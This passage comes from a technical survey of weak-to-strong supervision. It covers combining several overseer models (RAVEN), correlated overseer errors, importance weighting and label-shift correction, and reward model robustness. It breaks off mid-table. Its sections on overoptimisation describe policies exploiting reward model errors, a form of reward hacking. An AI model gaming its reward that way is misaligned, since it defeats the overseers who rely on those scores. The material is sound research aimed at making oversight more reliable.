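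RAVEN also helps when overseers label the same kind of data they were trained on. When overseers trained on harmlessness comparisons labelled more of them, RAVEN raised PGR from 23.3% to 52.8%. It therefore seems to be a better way of using several overseers in general, so its gains don't measure how much harm a shift has done.

On images, most of the benefit came from using three overseers, which raised PGR from 1.8% to 10.4%. Adding the warm-up alone brought it to 10.7%, adding the learned weights alone to 14.3%, and adding both to 16.1%. Giving every case its own set of weights did worse (11.7%), probably because so many weights are hard to learn. A student trained only on the labels of the best single overseer, picked using true labels, reached 15.0%, so RAVEN did about as well as a developer who knew which overseer to trust.

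RAVEN didn't always find the best overseer. The standard deviation of the three overseers' accuracies averaged 8.4 points when it failed and 5.2 when it succeeded. It therefore tended to fail when the overseers differed more in accuracy, which is when the choice between them matters more. This fits the theory's assumption, since two poor overseers can pull the average away from a good one.

### When overseers make the same mistakes

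RAVEN's warm-up treats unanimous labels as safe. These labels are safer when the overseers make their mistakes independently, but models trained on the same mix of cases have the same gaps in their training data.

Suppose the software company trains three graders, each as accurate as the original one (95% on routine changes and 60% on security changes), and keeps the backlog cases where all three agree. The table compares graders whose errors are all independent with graders that make identical errors on security changes.

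| | Independent errors | Identical errors on security changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the backlog on which all three agree | 57% | 93% |
| Security changes among these | 25% | 54% |
| Agreed labels that are right | 94% | 78% |

A single grader labels 77.5% of the backlog correctly, so requiring agreement adds almost no accuracy if the graders share their errors on security changes. Security changes would then also make up more of the selected cases than the 50% they make up in the backlog. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that disagreement among overseers gives no information about an error they all share, so the labels alone would not reveal the problem.

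Real models fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models are both wrong as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two graders that are each wrong on 40% of security changes would both be wrong on 16% of them if ρ were 0, and on 40% if ρ were 1. The researchers asked 15 language models to judge true and false claims. For some pairs, as many as 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

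Combining models from different families, an obvious remedy, did little to reduce shared errors in one set of tests. Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activations and found that mixing families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered more, so switching to a more diverse but less accurate overseer can make oversight worse.

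Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Better models may not solve the problem, since both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors.

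The overseers in Jeon and colleagues' experiments may have made some of the same mistakes. In all five text settings with a shift, the student learned less from the plain average of three overseers than from a single overseer. Averaging should have helped if the overseers' mistakes had been mostly independent.

Overseers were also trained on different sources, with separate AlexNets for different camera locations, hospitals or periods. Students trained with just one of these overseers had an average PGR of −2.1%. Averaging the overseers equally raised this to 5.5%. RAVEN raised it to 10.5%, less than the 16.1% it achieved with overseers that differed only in their seeds.

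Part of that difference comes from how PGR is calculated. On iWildCam, the overseers with different sources started out more accurate (53.8% against 43.8%), which left less to gain. RAVEN's student also ended up more accurate (56.0% against 52.8%). But on Camelyon17 and FMoW, the students were less accurate, by 2.2 and 3.5 points respectively, so separate sources don't guarantee better labels. The paper doesn't report how often the overseers were wrong on the same cases, so we can't tell whether separate sources make their errors more independent.

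### Larger language models

No 2026 test repeats this design exactly, but two come close. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used students with up to 14 billion parameters and tried to identify which of the overseer's labels were correct, rather than which overseer was best. Their trust function is a small network that uses the overseer's internal activations to estimate the probability that the overseer's answer is right. They trained it on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, applied it to five other sets, and gave the student only the highest-scoring labels.

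A 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student scored 80.9% with the filtered labels, 81.2% with true labels and 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels. Across eight combinations of models, the filtered labels gave results statistically indistinguishable from those with true labels in five cases and better results in one. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried keeping only the cases on which two overseers agreed. This helped some students, but the three largest Qwen students scored about one point lower than with a random selection.

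Comparing these results with Jeon and colleagues' requires some care. The OLMo2 student scored 73.8% before any training, far above its overseer's 43.1%, which already amounts to a PGR of 81%. The overseers were also general pretrained models whose training mix the researchers didn't control, so the unfamiliar data tested the filter rather than the overseers. The filter transferred well to new questions in the same format, but much less well to a different kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

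PGR also depends heavily on the training method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days tuning four known methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Automated researchers based on Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. A low PGR with the simplest training method is therefore a poor guide to what better methods could achieve. However, a method tuned on one dataset may not work as well when the overseer labels unfamiliar data.

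Le and colleagues tested the case where the overseer labels familiar data and only the test data is unfamiliar. The overseer, a reward model with 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, learned from half of a preference dataset and labelled the other half for an 8-billion-parameter student. The researchers then tested both models on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One overseer's accuracy fell from 74.0% on its own dataset to 53.0% on another, where guessing gives 50%.

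The students mostly kept their advantage over their overseers on unfamiliar datasets. Those trained in the simplest way beat their overseers in 22 of 24 tests, by up to 5.8 points. Comparing these results with those on ImageNet-C suggests that unfamiliar data harms a student's performance more when the overseer has to label it than when the student is tested on it after training on familiar data. However, the tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion.

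On the unfamiliar datasets, these students scored on average 6.4 points below a model trained on true labels from the same dataset. Le and colleagues calculate that 5.2 of those points come from training on a different dataset and would remain even if the student had learned from true labels there. The weak labels account for the other 1.2 points or so. Le and colleagues reduced that 1.2-point loss to 0.2 points by penalising the student when its internal representations moved away from those of the pretrained model.

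## Can reweighting the overseer's training data repair its labels?

RAVEN and the trust functions are meant to pick out the overseers' better labels without changing the overseers. A developer who still has the overseer's training data can also retrain the overseer, giving more weight to cases that are common in the pool. Statisticians understand this method well for small models. In large neural networks, the effect of the weighting can fade during training, although there are several ways to preserve it.

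### The importance-weighting identity

The developer wants a low average loss on the pool but has true labels only for the training mix. Write p_S(x) and p_T(x) for how common a case x is in the training mix and in the pool, and ℓ(x, y) for the overseer's loss on x when the right answer is y. The average loss on the pool is

Σ p_T(x) p(y|x) ℓ(x, y)

where the sum runs over all cases and answers. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns this into

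Σ p_S(x) p(y|x) × w(x) ℓ(x, y), with w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

which is an average over the training mix, with the loss on each case multiplied by its importance weight w(x). An overseer that minimises the weighted loss on its old cases therefore minimises, on average, the ordinary loss on the pool.

The derivation requires the right answers p(y|x) to be the same in both distributions, since the same term appears in both sums. It also requires p_S(x) to be nonzero for every case in the pool, because the formula divides by it. If the security overhaul introduced an encryption library that never appears in the grader's training mix, there are no old cases to upweight.

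Say the company's grader learned from 1,000 changes, 950 of them routine and 50 about security, while the pool is split evenly. The weight of a routine change is 0.50 / 0.95, or about 0.53, and the weight of a security change is 0.50 / 0.05 = 10. Each group then has a total weight of 500. But the 500 for security still comes from 50 changes, so anything unusual about those 50 counts ten times over. The standard measure of this cost is the effective sample size,

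(Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average with the same variance, if the losses vary equally for all cases. Here it is 1,000² / 5,263, or about 190. Labelling another 450 changes from the same mix would raise it only to about 275. Labelling another 450 security changes would raise it to about 1,310.

Whether reweighting is worth the smaller effective sample depends on the overseer. In the earlier curve example, a straight line fitted to y = x² with 5% rare cases had an error of 0.265 on an evenly split pool. Weighting common cases by 0.53 and rare cases by 10 reduces this to 0.089, the lowest error any line can achieve. With 1,000 training cases and a noise variance of 0.01, the smaller effective sample adds only about 0.001 to the error. The quadratic could already represent the whole curve, so weighting only raises its error on the pool due to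 noise, by about 45%.

### Estimating the weights

If the developer knows each group's share of the training mix and of the pool, they can calculate the weights from those shares. Otherwise, they have to estimate the weights from two sets of unlabelled cases, one from the training mix and one from the pool.

One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to predict whether a case came from the training data or the pool, as *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives a case a probability c of coming from the pool, the weight is c / (1 − c). For the company, a security change comes from the pool with probability 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%, which again gives a weight of 10.

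Kernel mean matching instead chooses weights that make the weighted averages of the training cases equal to the averages of the pool. Kimura and Hino point out that matching only a few averages, such as the mean length of a change, can give the wrong weights even with unlimited data. The method therefore uses a kernel, which measures how similar two cases are, to match a very large set of averages.

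Direct ratio estimation fits a function r(x) to the ratio itself. One version minimises the squared difference between r(x) and w(x), averaged over the training mix. This may look impossible, since w(x) is unknown, but expanding the square gives

(average of r² over the training mix) − 2 × (average of r over the pool) + a constant

and the developer can calculate both averages from unlabelled cases.

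Ratio estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy that builds a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplies the ratios between neighbours, so that a ratio of 1,000 might become three ratios of 10.

The weights also respond to differences between the training mix and the backlog that are unrelated to the answer. Suppose half of the backlog uses a new code formatter, compared with a tenth of the training mix, and formatting is unrelated to both safety and topic. Weighting for the formatter as well as for security would cut the effective sample size from 190 to about 68 without correcting any additional error. Jiao and colleagues show that such irrelevant shifts can add variance even when the developer knows the ratio exactly. Their method first learns a compact representation of what predicts the answer, then estimates the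 weights within it. It had the highest mean accuracy of the four variants they compared on six datasets. But the representation may discard something that matters for the pool, in which case the relation between representation and answer can differ between the two distributions.

### Weaker weights

Full weights are right on average, but a few cases with very large weights can dominate the fit. There are three common ways to tone them down:

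- **Flattening** replaces w with w^λ, where λ is between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting).
- **Relative weights** replace w with w / (αw + 1 − α), which can never exceed 1/α.
- **Clipping** sets every weight above some limit to that limit.

All three add some bias to reduce variance. The table shows them applied to the straight line from the curve example, with 950 common and 50 rare training cases and an evenly split pool. The error column assumes unlimited data, so it includes the bias but not the variance.

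| Weights | Common case | Rare case | Rare share of total weight | Effective sample size | Error on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.265 |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 0.73 | 3.16 | 19% | 718 | 0.110 |
| Relative, α = 0.2 | 0.58 | 3.57 | 24% | 557 | 0.099 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.53 | 5 | 33% | 372 | 0.092 |
| Full | 0.53 | 10 | 50% | 190 | 0.089 |

Flattening the weights with λ = 0.5 removes 88% of the error that full weighting would remove, and it keeps an effective sample size of 718. The trade-off won't always be this favourable, but partial weighting is a sensible default when the rare group is small.

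Developers usually choose λ by weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the error on each held-out training case by that case's importance weight. Zhang, Xie and Zhang instead fit the model at several values of λ and average the predictions. They prove that if the model is misspecified, this does as well as the best possible combination of those fits, given plentiful data. If the model is correctly specified, a version with a stronger penalty moves towards no weighting. The developer therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the model is correctly specified, which tests on the training mix may not reveal.

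Relative weights can also be used to estimate full ones. When the true ratio has no upper limit, Liu, Fan and colleagues estimate the relative weight r, cap it, and convert it to a full weight with w = (1 − α)r / (1 − αr). In the table, this formula turns 3.57 back into 10. A bounded quantity is easier to estimate, and the cap can rise as more unlabelled cases become available.

### Correcting an overseer that nobody can retrain

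Sometimes retraining isn't an option, for instance because the overseer is another company's model. If the change is a label shift, the developer can correct its probabilities afterwards. Under label shift the cases that go with each answer stay the same, so Bayes' theorem gives

new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p). Suppose an overseer trained at a 50% base rate gives a change an 80% chance of being unsafe, which is odds of 4. If only 5% of the pool is unsafe, the base odds fall from 1 to 0.053. The corrected odds are 0.21, or a probability of about 17%, and the label changes from "unsafe" to "safe".

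The correction can also fix the earlier overseer that learned to ignore its warning light and pass everything. On a pool where half the changes are unsafe, its corrected probability that a change is unsafe is 90% when the light is on and 10% when it is off, so it would start to follow the light again. This requires access to the overseer's probabilities, because its verdicts were "safe" every time and can't be corrected on their own.

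Reweighting changes how dangerous a case must look before the overseer flags it, as when a human reviewer adopts a stricter or looser criterion. It doesn't change which of two cases looks more dangerous, so the overseer gets no better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones.

Reweighting also requires the pool's base rate, which the developer has to estimate without true labels. The confusion-matrix method estimates it using the overseer's error rates, which are measured on the training mix and don't change under label shift. If an overseer flags 90% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones, and a share π of the pool is unsafe, it will flag 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) of the pool. If it flags 14%, then π is 5%. With more than two possible answers, the method solves a system of linear equations.

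This works badly for an overseer that can hardly tell the answers apart. With the rates above, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share shifts the estimate of π by 1.25 points. If the overseer flagged 60% of unsafe changes and 40% of safe ones, the same error would shift it by 5 points. Kimura and Hino's error bound for this method likewise grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to one that can't be inverted.

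Expectation-maximisation (EM) uses the probabilities instead of the verdicts:

1. Start with the base rate of the training mix.
2. Correct every probability in the pool for the current base rate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new base rate, and repeat from step 2 until it settles.

Suppose the same overseer gives 90% to every change it flags and 10% to every change it passes. Starting from 50%, the estimates are 21%, 12%, 9% and 8%, and keep falling towards 5%.

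*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that EM has generally beaten the confusion-matrix method in earlier comparisons. But EM needs well-calibrated probabilities for every answer, and neural networks are often overconfident. The paper's alternative first counts the predicted answers for the most confident cases. It then takes the remaining cases in order of confidence, using the running count to correct each prediction before adding it to the count. The method uses only the top answer for each case, so it can tolerate poorer calibration. It consistently beat EM on two standard sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, it assumes that the classifier is fairly accurate and that its most confident answers are nearly all correct, and these assumptions may not hold for a weak overseer labeling an unfamiliar pool.

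None of these estimates is reliable if the unsafe changes in the pool are of a kind the overseer wasn't trained on. The overseer might then flag only half of them, and the confusion-matrix method would underestimate the base rate as a result.

### Weights that fade during training

The obvious way to use importance weights with a neural network is to multiply each training case's loss by its weight. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this can have almost no lasting effect. They trained convolutional networks on 5,000 cat and 5,000 dog photos for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), with relative weights for the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect disappeared as the networks learned to classify every training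 image correctly.

The networks also came to agree about individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. The 82% figure is based on majority votes over nine seeds, which are steadier than single models. Removing training images from one class changed the predictions, but weights meant to offset the resulting imbalance didn't restore the balance.

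*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025), a small replication, found the same fading on cats and dogs. Its additional test of covariate shift provides little evidence, because all the models, weighted or not, stayed at about 50% accuracy on a two-class task.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain why this happens. Call a case's margin m the amount by which the network's score favours the right answer. For large margins, the cross-entropy loss is about e^(−m), so a weight w makes it

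w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 10 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 10, or 2.3, from the margin. Once the network classifies every training case correctly, it can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its parameters. The margins then grow without limit, so a fixed offset of 2.3 matters less and less.

Consider a one-dimensional example. The two training changes closest to the boundary are a safe one at x = 0 and an unsafe one at x = 1. The overseer calculates ax + b and flags a change if the result is positive. With a weight of w on the unsafe change, the loss is e^b + w × e^(−a−b), and for a given slope a the best boundary is at

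x = ½ − ln(w) / (2a)

With w = 10 and a slope of 5, the boundary is at 0.27, so the overseer flags many of the changes in between. With a slope of 50, the boundary is at 0.48, almost where it would be without weights.

If the model can separate the training cases, its boundary moves toward the middle of the widest gap between the two classes as training continues. Giving a case a weight of 10 is equivalent to including it ten times, and copies of a case don't move the gap, so the weights don't change where the boundary ends up. Xu and colleagues prove this for linear models and give a similar result for a class of neural networks. They also find that the boundary approaches its limit very slowly and that the weights affect how fast it does so. If the model can't separate the training cases, the weights keep some influence on the boundary however long training runs.

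This resembles the result that weighting doesn't help a well-specified model, because a network that fits every training case has no errors left to trade off. But a grader could fit all 50 of its security changes and still label only 60% of those in the backlog correctly. The problem would then be that its training data covers security changes too thinly, and reweighting adds no information about the cases it hasn't seen.

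### Ways to keep the effect

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function. They replace its exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as 1/m for large margins. In the one-dimensional example, the best boundary is then at

x = 1 / (1 + √w)

which is 0.24 for a weight of 10, however steep the slope becomes. In tests on images with imbalanced classes and on faces with a misleading cue, this loss was up to 9% more accurate than weighted cross-entropy.

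In their theory, the best weights are also much larger than the usual ones. When one class was ten times as common as the other, the best weight for the rare class was around 1,000. This is the opposite of flattening because the theory assumes far more features than training cases, so the model can fit every case, whereas flattening protects a smaller model from a few noisy ones.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, keeps the slope from growing. Byrd and Lipton found that it preserved some of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. They objected that the strength of the weighting then depends on the size of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to how common the cases are in the pool.

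Early stopping works for a similar reason. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. A weighted overseer trained that briefly would probably still reflect its weights. The developer can check by comparing how often the overseer flags changes when trained with and without the weights.

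*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows how weights affect learning before training finishes. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images for each of two digits and 10 for each of two others. Without weights, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 and common from rare ones by step 150, but didn't tell the rare digits apart until step 183. With weights, it had made broadly balanced progress on all of them by step 70. In their simplified model of a network, the time needed to learn a distinction depends on how strongly it features in the labels. Weights even out these times, but the weighted and unweighted networks eventually reach the same solution. Stopping early therefore preserves the benefit to the rare cases, but choosing when to stop requires some held-out cases that resemble the pool.

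Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) changes the training objective to minimising the average loss of whichever group is currently doing worst, so the weights on the groups shift during training. The developer can use it without knowing the mix of the pool, because the error on any mix of the same groups is at most the error on the worst of them. However, each training case needs a group label, which is often difficult to obtain. *ProME* (2026) addresses the case where the training data have no group labels and the method has to infer substitutes.

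Group DRO can also fail when the network fits all its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and no group stands out as the worst. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Sagawa and colleagues in which group DRO helped only with regularisation.

Even a successful group method can't protect against a change within the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the make-up of the minority group between training and testing. On the original data, one competing method had slightly better worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method, but its performance dropped by about 34.7% after the change. For the company, the equivalent is a backlog with more security changes than the training data, and of a different kind.

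### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a network is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute. If those features contain the information needed to judge rare cases, refitting the last layer alone may be enough. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the network as usual, freezes the earlier layers, and fits a new last layer on held-out cases with equal numbers from each group.

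Earlier work had suggested that refitting the last layer helps even when the held-out cases are as imbalanced as the original training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two image datasets and two text datasets, with minority groups ranging from 5% of the majority groups' size to equal size. Retraining generally improved accuracy on the worst group only when the held-out cases were better balanced than the original ones. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer was still far from the widest-gap solution, so training in this setting stays far from the limit where reweighting has no effect.

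A related method, automatic feature reweighting, doesn't need group labels. It weights each held-out case in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the right answer and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, a case with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues attribute the method's success to the weights indirectly balancing the groups, since the cases on which a biased network does poorly come disproportionately from minority groups.

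With few cases, the usual weights are too small. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derive the weight on the rare class that makes a last layer equally accurate on both classes. If the rare class has a share π of the cases, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of cases, the weight is

R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ), with R = (1 − π) / π

R is the usual weight, and the rest compensates for limited data. Suppose 5% of 1,000 retraining cases are unsafe, so R is 19. The weight should then be 23.5 with 20 features, 37 with 50, and 181 with 90. With 100 or more features, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal.

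An alternative to weighting is to discard safe cases until the classes are the same size, which leaves 100 cases out of 1,000. With 50 features and class averages four standard deviations apart, the formulas give an error rate of 9.1% for discarding and 4.8% for weighting, compared with 2.3% for the best possible rule. Discarding worked better than weighting in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, but their networks could fit every training case, which this last layer can't.

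The derivation assumes normally distributed features and a squared loss. On real images, Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of features with an estimate of how many carried most of the variation, which was only two or three. With 20 retraining cases, the larger weights then clearly improved accuracy on the worse class. With 1,000 cases, the correction was negligible, and neither the corrected weight nor the usual one was best on the face images.

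Equal numbers from each group may not be necessary either. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the balanced sets in four last-layer methods with imbalanced ones of the same size, chosen by its own allocation rule. On bird and face images, worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This matters when minority labels are expensive, as they would be for security changes.

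Refitting the grader's last layer on a better mix is probably the most practical of these repairs for the company, because it takes little compute and its weights have a predictable effect. But it can't help if the frozen features don't capture whatever makes a security change dangerous. None of these experiments trained a student on the repaired model's labels, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a student.

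### Weighting the pool for the student

A developer can also apply importance weights when training the student. These weights adjust the pool to match the target, whereas the overseer's weights adjust its training mix to match the pool. Half of the company's backlog concerns security but only a fifth of the review queue does, so the student's weights would be 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 for a routine change and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 for a security change.

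Applying these weights raises the measured accuracy of the grader's labels from 77.5% to 88%, but it doesn't change any of the labels. The 10,000 labels still include 2,250 errors, and 40% of the labels on security changes are still wrong. Weighting the pool only reduces the effect of the security labels on the student's training.

Applied to the pool, the identity gives the student's average loss on the target, measured against the overseer's labels. Even with perfect weights and an unlimited pool, the student would therefore be trained to match the overseer's labels on the target, including the wrong ones.

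Retraining the overseer can change the labels. If weighting raised the grader's accuracy on security changes from 60% to 80% and lowered it on routine changes from 95% to 93%, the backlog's labels would contain 1,350 errors instead of 2,250. Those accuracies are optimistic for a grader that has seen only 50 security changes, but no weights on the pool could achieve this reduction in label errors.

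Some weighting methods that suit the overseer would be harmful when training the student. Automatic feature reweighting emphasises the cases where a model disagrees with the given label. These are often neglected minority cases when an overseer is trained on true labels, but when a student is trained on weak labels, the student would be right and the overseer wrong in many of them. Liu, Dong and Lei's method does the reverse and keeps the cases on which the student is confident.

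Weights on the pool can also lose their effect as training continues, for the same reason as weights on the training mix. If a student trains until it reproduces every weak label, the weights will end up making little difference, and the student will also have learned all 2,250 errors.

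## How well do reward models judge responses unlike their training data?

Reweighting the training data to match new cases requires a sample of those cases. When a reward model's training ends, the responses it will score don't exist yet, because the policy writes them during reinforcement learning. Either the prompt or the response can differ from the reward model's training data. Users may ask for things that were missing from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning also makes high-scoring responses more common, which moves the policy away from the responses that people compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the reward model's data typically match the policy's responses only in the first step of the policy's training.

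### Translated prompts and translated responses

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of shifts in prompts and shifts in responses separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an open reward model on human comparisons of English summaries, which resembled its training data. They then translated the texts to be summarised (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

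| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a reward model assigns 80% probability to its choice in each of 100 comparisons and 65 of those choices are right, the gap for that group is 15 percentage points.

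Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. This may be partly because the predicted preference depends only on r₂ − r₁, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. If an unusual prompt raises or lowers both scores by the same amount, the error cancels, but an error specific to one response remains in the difference.

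LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the responses at random to vary the size of the shift. When the responses were slightly garbled, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it was overconfident. When they were heavily garbled, its confidence fell too and its calibration became excellent, though it isn't clear that the human preferences still applied to text this damaged. Responses that differ only moderately from the training data are therefore more dangerous, and a policy produces many of these during training.

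Accuracy fell less than the researchers expected even when the prompts were entirely random words. The reward model must have been scoring many summaries with little reference to the text they summarised, which may explain some of its apparent robustness to new prompts.

### The overoptimisation curve

Optimising for a reward model's score selects for its errors, so they show up more often than in a test set. Suppose one response in 100 is bad but scores higher than any good response. These errors hardly affect the model's accuracy on randomly chosen pairs. But a developer who generates 100 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n sampling, will get a bad response 63% of the time.

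In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy is optimised against a reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used these "gold" scores to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of them, and optimised a policy against each small model. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, a decline called overoptimisation.

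The researchers measured the distance d between the optimised policy and the original one as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. They found that the gold score follows

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it erodes. With best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1.0 when n is about 150. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses would give 0.66, which is worse than choosing the best of 10 (0.83). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

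Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not test it directly. They favour it because random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If a score is the true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, and both are normally distributed, half of any increase in the score is real, so optimisation is less effective than it looks but never makes the responses worse.

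Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores were more robust to optimisation. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring for weak overseers of strong students, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, the gain over the original policy is at most about

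σ√(2 × min(K, ln(2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the true scores, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning behind the second limit is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about any others. The best a policy can do is to pick the best relevant response among those, and the maximum of many normally distributed values grows very slowly with their number. By this rule, ten times as many comparisons support only 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

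The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, raised the total number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and the tests used new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve based on ln M did almost as well as √(ln M). Over this range √(ln M) rises from 2.5 to 3.6, so collecting more comparisons only slowly makes a reward model withstand more optimisation.

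The rise and fall also occurs outside these synthetic set-ups. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that a model's overall performance rose and then fell during RLHF, while the diversity of its responses declined continuously.

A policy doesn't always learn to exploit its judge during a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a policy with 1.7 billion parameters against a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Measured against an answer key the judge never saw, its expected calibration error on the policy's changing answers was 7.4%, compared with 14.1% for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy had found no way to inflate it. The questions each had a single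 correct answer, and a longer run might still have exposed a weakness.

### Good benchmark scores, poor training runs

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark built mostly from unpublished prompts written by real users. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the older RewardBench, but unfamiliar prompts can't explain the whole drop, because the new benchmark usually involves picking the best of four responses rather than the better of two. A reward model that ranks the correct response above any one wrong response 90% of the time would rank it above all three 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

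Scores on the new benchmark predicted fairly well how well a reward model would pick the best of 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results poorly when Malik and colleagues tested 17 reward models. Among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. It dropped even more when they came from different base models, and some of the highest-scoring reward models then failed to improve the policy.

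*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, reports a similar surprise. Its developers used an open reward model to score existing pairs of responses from several datasets, and the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was widest on HelpSteer3, a set of varied and often complex instructions. During training, however, the same reward model had trouble consistently scoring the policy's own responses to those instructions.

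A training run can go poorly even when the reward model judges responses correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than less accurate ones if it gives all of the policy's responses nearly the same score, because the policy then has little to learn from. A poor policy is therefore weaker evidence of a shift than a drop in the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses.

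### From one preference dataset to another

Results from Le and colleagues show how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on one preference dataset and tested on another that supposedly measures the same quality. The table covers their 8-billion-parameter Llama reward models, trained on true labels. The first three datasets concern helpfulness and the last three harmlessness.

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
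|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
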